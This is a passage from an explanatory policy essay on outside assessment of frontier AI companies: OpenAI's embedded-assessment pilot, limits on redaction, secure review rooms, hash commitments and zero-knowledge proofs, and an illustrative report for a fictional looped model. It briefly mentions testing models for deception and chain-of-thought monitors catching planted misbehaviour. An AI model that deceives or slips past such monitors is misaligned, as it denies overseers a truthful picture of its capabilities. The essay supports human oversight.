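| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

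Anthropic's ban on sharing the architecture matters most for a change like the one to the sixty-layer model. The company considers such information especially likely to leak, according to Hindustan Times. The fear is reasonable, because someone can reveal an architectural idea in conversation. But if the fictional company used the same terms, METR could test the model and find that it had improved, while the engineers could not mention the extra passes and METR would have no particular reason to ask about them. The company might solve this problem by agreeing to share a depth figure without revealing the design behind it.

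In OpenAI's summer pilot, the assessors could see internal code, but the public got only a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. Readers didn't know what OpenAI had removed, so they couldn't judge whether it mattered. METR had shown earlier in the year that this was avoidable. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. For a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the original and assessed whether the redactions were justified. A statement like this reveals no secrets and helps readers judge how far to trust the published version.

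On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and couldn't read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they can speak to. Mowshowitz also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes it because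 nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the assessors are credible.

These assessments could also miss a hidden capability change because OpenAI's first round concentrates on alignment and safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of tests for behaviour such as deception. METR may be better placed to find one because its work will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

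Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentioned an unreported change, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report, but it couldn't hide that it had declined to confirm something.

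### Review rooms and sealed records

In a secure review room, assessors read sensitive material on computers that never leave the building, and the company checks their notes before they go. Lawyers and experts in American patent cases have long examined source code in a similar way, and OpenAI's summer pilot used devices that stayed on the premises. The technology is ready, but assessors can still remember what they read, so a review room protects a long list of training settings much better than an idea that fits in a sentence. Assessors can get round this by requesting results without asking about the design. For example, a request to test the model at every setting the company's software allows would cover six passes even if the assessor had never heard of looping.

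A company can also use a cryptographic commitment, which lets others check later that a record hasn't been altered. The company writes down what it changed, adds a long random number, and runs both through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint on the day of the change. If a court or regulator later demands the record, the company hands it over with the random number, and anyone who has both can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. Changing a single digit of the record would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record that matches.

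The random number prevents a rival from guessing the record's contents. If the record contained only "passes: 4", a rival could calculate the fingerprints for 2, 3 and 4 passes and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number, the rival would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷, for each number of passes.

The company can also reveal one part of a record and keep the rest secret. Suppose the record has eight items, each with its own random number. The company calculates a fingerprint for each item, combines these in pairs to make four new fingerprints, then two, then one, and publishes the last. To prove how many training passes it used, the company reveals the item that records this number, that item's random number and three of the other fingerprints (log₂ 8 = 3). The regulator can then recalculate the published fingerprint without seeing the training examples.

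Hash functions need little computing power and are already widely used, so companies could start doing this immediately. But a commitment proves only that the record hasn't changed since the company committed to it. The company could have committed to a false record, or to several different records and later revealed whichever suited it. A public register with one entry for each version of a model would prevent companies from choosing among several records, but detecting a false one would still require inspections or a whistleblower.

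Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle do more, because they show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A company might prove that the design in its sealed record has a depth below 25,000. This looks feasible because depth is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to prove that the model answering customers' questions actually has that design. Proving every step of a large model's computation still takes far too much computing power for routine use, and chips that can certify what they are running require trust in their maker, so sealed records can support inspections but can't yet replace them.

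### A report on the sixty-layer model

In December, the fictional company could file the following report. The test results, the capability levels and the monitoring figures are invented.

| Item | Contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | New version in use from 14 December 2026; earlier test results no longer apply | Public |
| General capability | 72% on the company's standard tasks, up from 60% | Public |
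| Dangerous capabilities | Hacking has risen from level 2 to level 3 in the company's safety framework; tests found no change in biology | Public, after a delay for hacking |
| Detailed test results | Score on each task, the harness, the number of attempts and examples of successful attacks | Regulator only |
| Depth in use | 22,320, up from 11,160 | Public |
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors caught 81% of planted misbehaviour, down from 90% | Public |
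| Kind of change | Four passes instead of two, after fine-tuning | Regulator only |
| Cost of the change | 0.1% of the original training compute | Regulator only |
| Room for further gains | 73% at six passes and 70% at eight | Regulator only |
| Safeguards | Stricter filters on hacking requests and tighter control of the weights | Public |
| Outside check | Who checked the report, what they could not see, and whether redactions affected their conclusions | Public |
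| Recipe | Training examples, learning rate and the technique that keeps extra passes stable | Withheld, with a public fingerprint |

Publishing the depth is a judgement call. It may let rivals guess that the model is looped, but research on looping is already public, and safety researchers need the figure to know which tests to repeat. Rivals would probably learn more from knowing that such a cheap change was enough, so the company reports the cost only to the regulator, which needs it to judge how easily someone who stole the weights could make the same change. If the method also worked on models that anyone can download, even the depth might reveal too much, and the company could publish a range instead.

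The figures for six and eight passes suggest that the company has little more to gain by turning up the same setting, at least with this version of the weights. A score alone would not show this. The regulator would have to ask for these figures again after the next fine-tuning run.

If hacking ability had risen sharply, the coordinator could warn the operators of important systems before that row was published. The delay should have a fixed end date so the company can't extend it indefinitely. A regulator who found something odd in the report could send an assessor to examine the recipe in a review room, without taking a copy.

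### Leaks, expertise and vague reports

The regulator's copy reveals that a short fine-tuning run can make extra passes useful, but not the recipe for doing it. If 15 officials could read it and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%. The regulator could reduce that by letting only two or three officials see the sensitive rows, or by reading them on the company's premises. Companies also worry that assessors might take secrets to a rival, and OpenAI has rules for its programme on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A small risk of leaking an idea that others may soon find anyway seems worth taking if otherwise no official would know about the change.

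Officials may also struggle to understand the reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues concede that companies and civil society hold much of the expertise on advanced models, and that the government will take time to build its own. The coordinator doesn't need to know how looping works to pass on a warning about hacking, but someone has to notice if the company tested six passes with a poor harness. Embedded assessors could check the technical rows and leave the decisions to officials. The system would then depend heavily on a few organisations, such as METR, which works with Anthropic and OpenAI and relies on them for access.

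A report can also comply with a rule and still be useless to its readers. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, unprompted, that current definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. They fear that companies could report too much to protect themselves, or too little because they don't know whether the law would protect them. If a company reported only "improved cyber capabilities", an electricity company would have no reason to bring forward a repair, and a regulator would have no way to choose the next test. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and agencies to agree on a common language for reports. That could include a fixed list of items, with scores from before and after the change, and a rule that companies must say when they have left an item blank.
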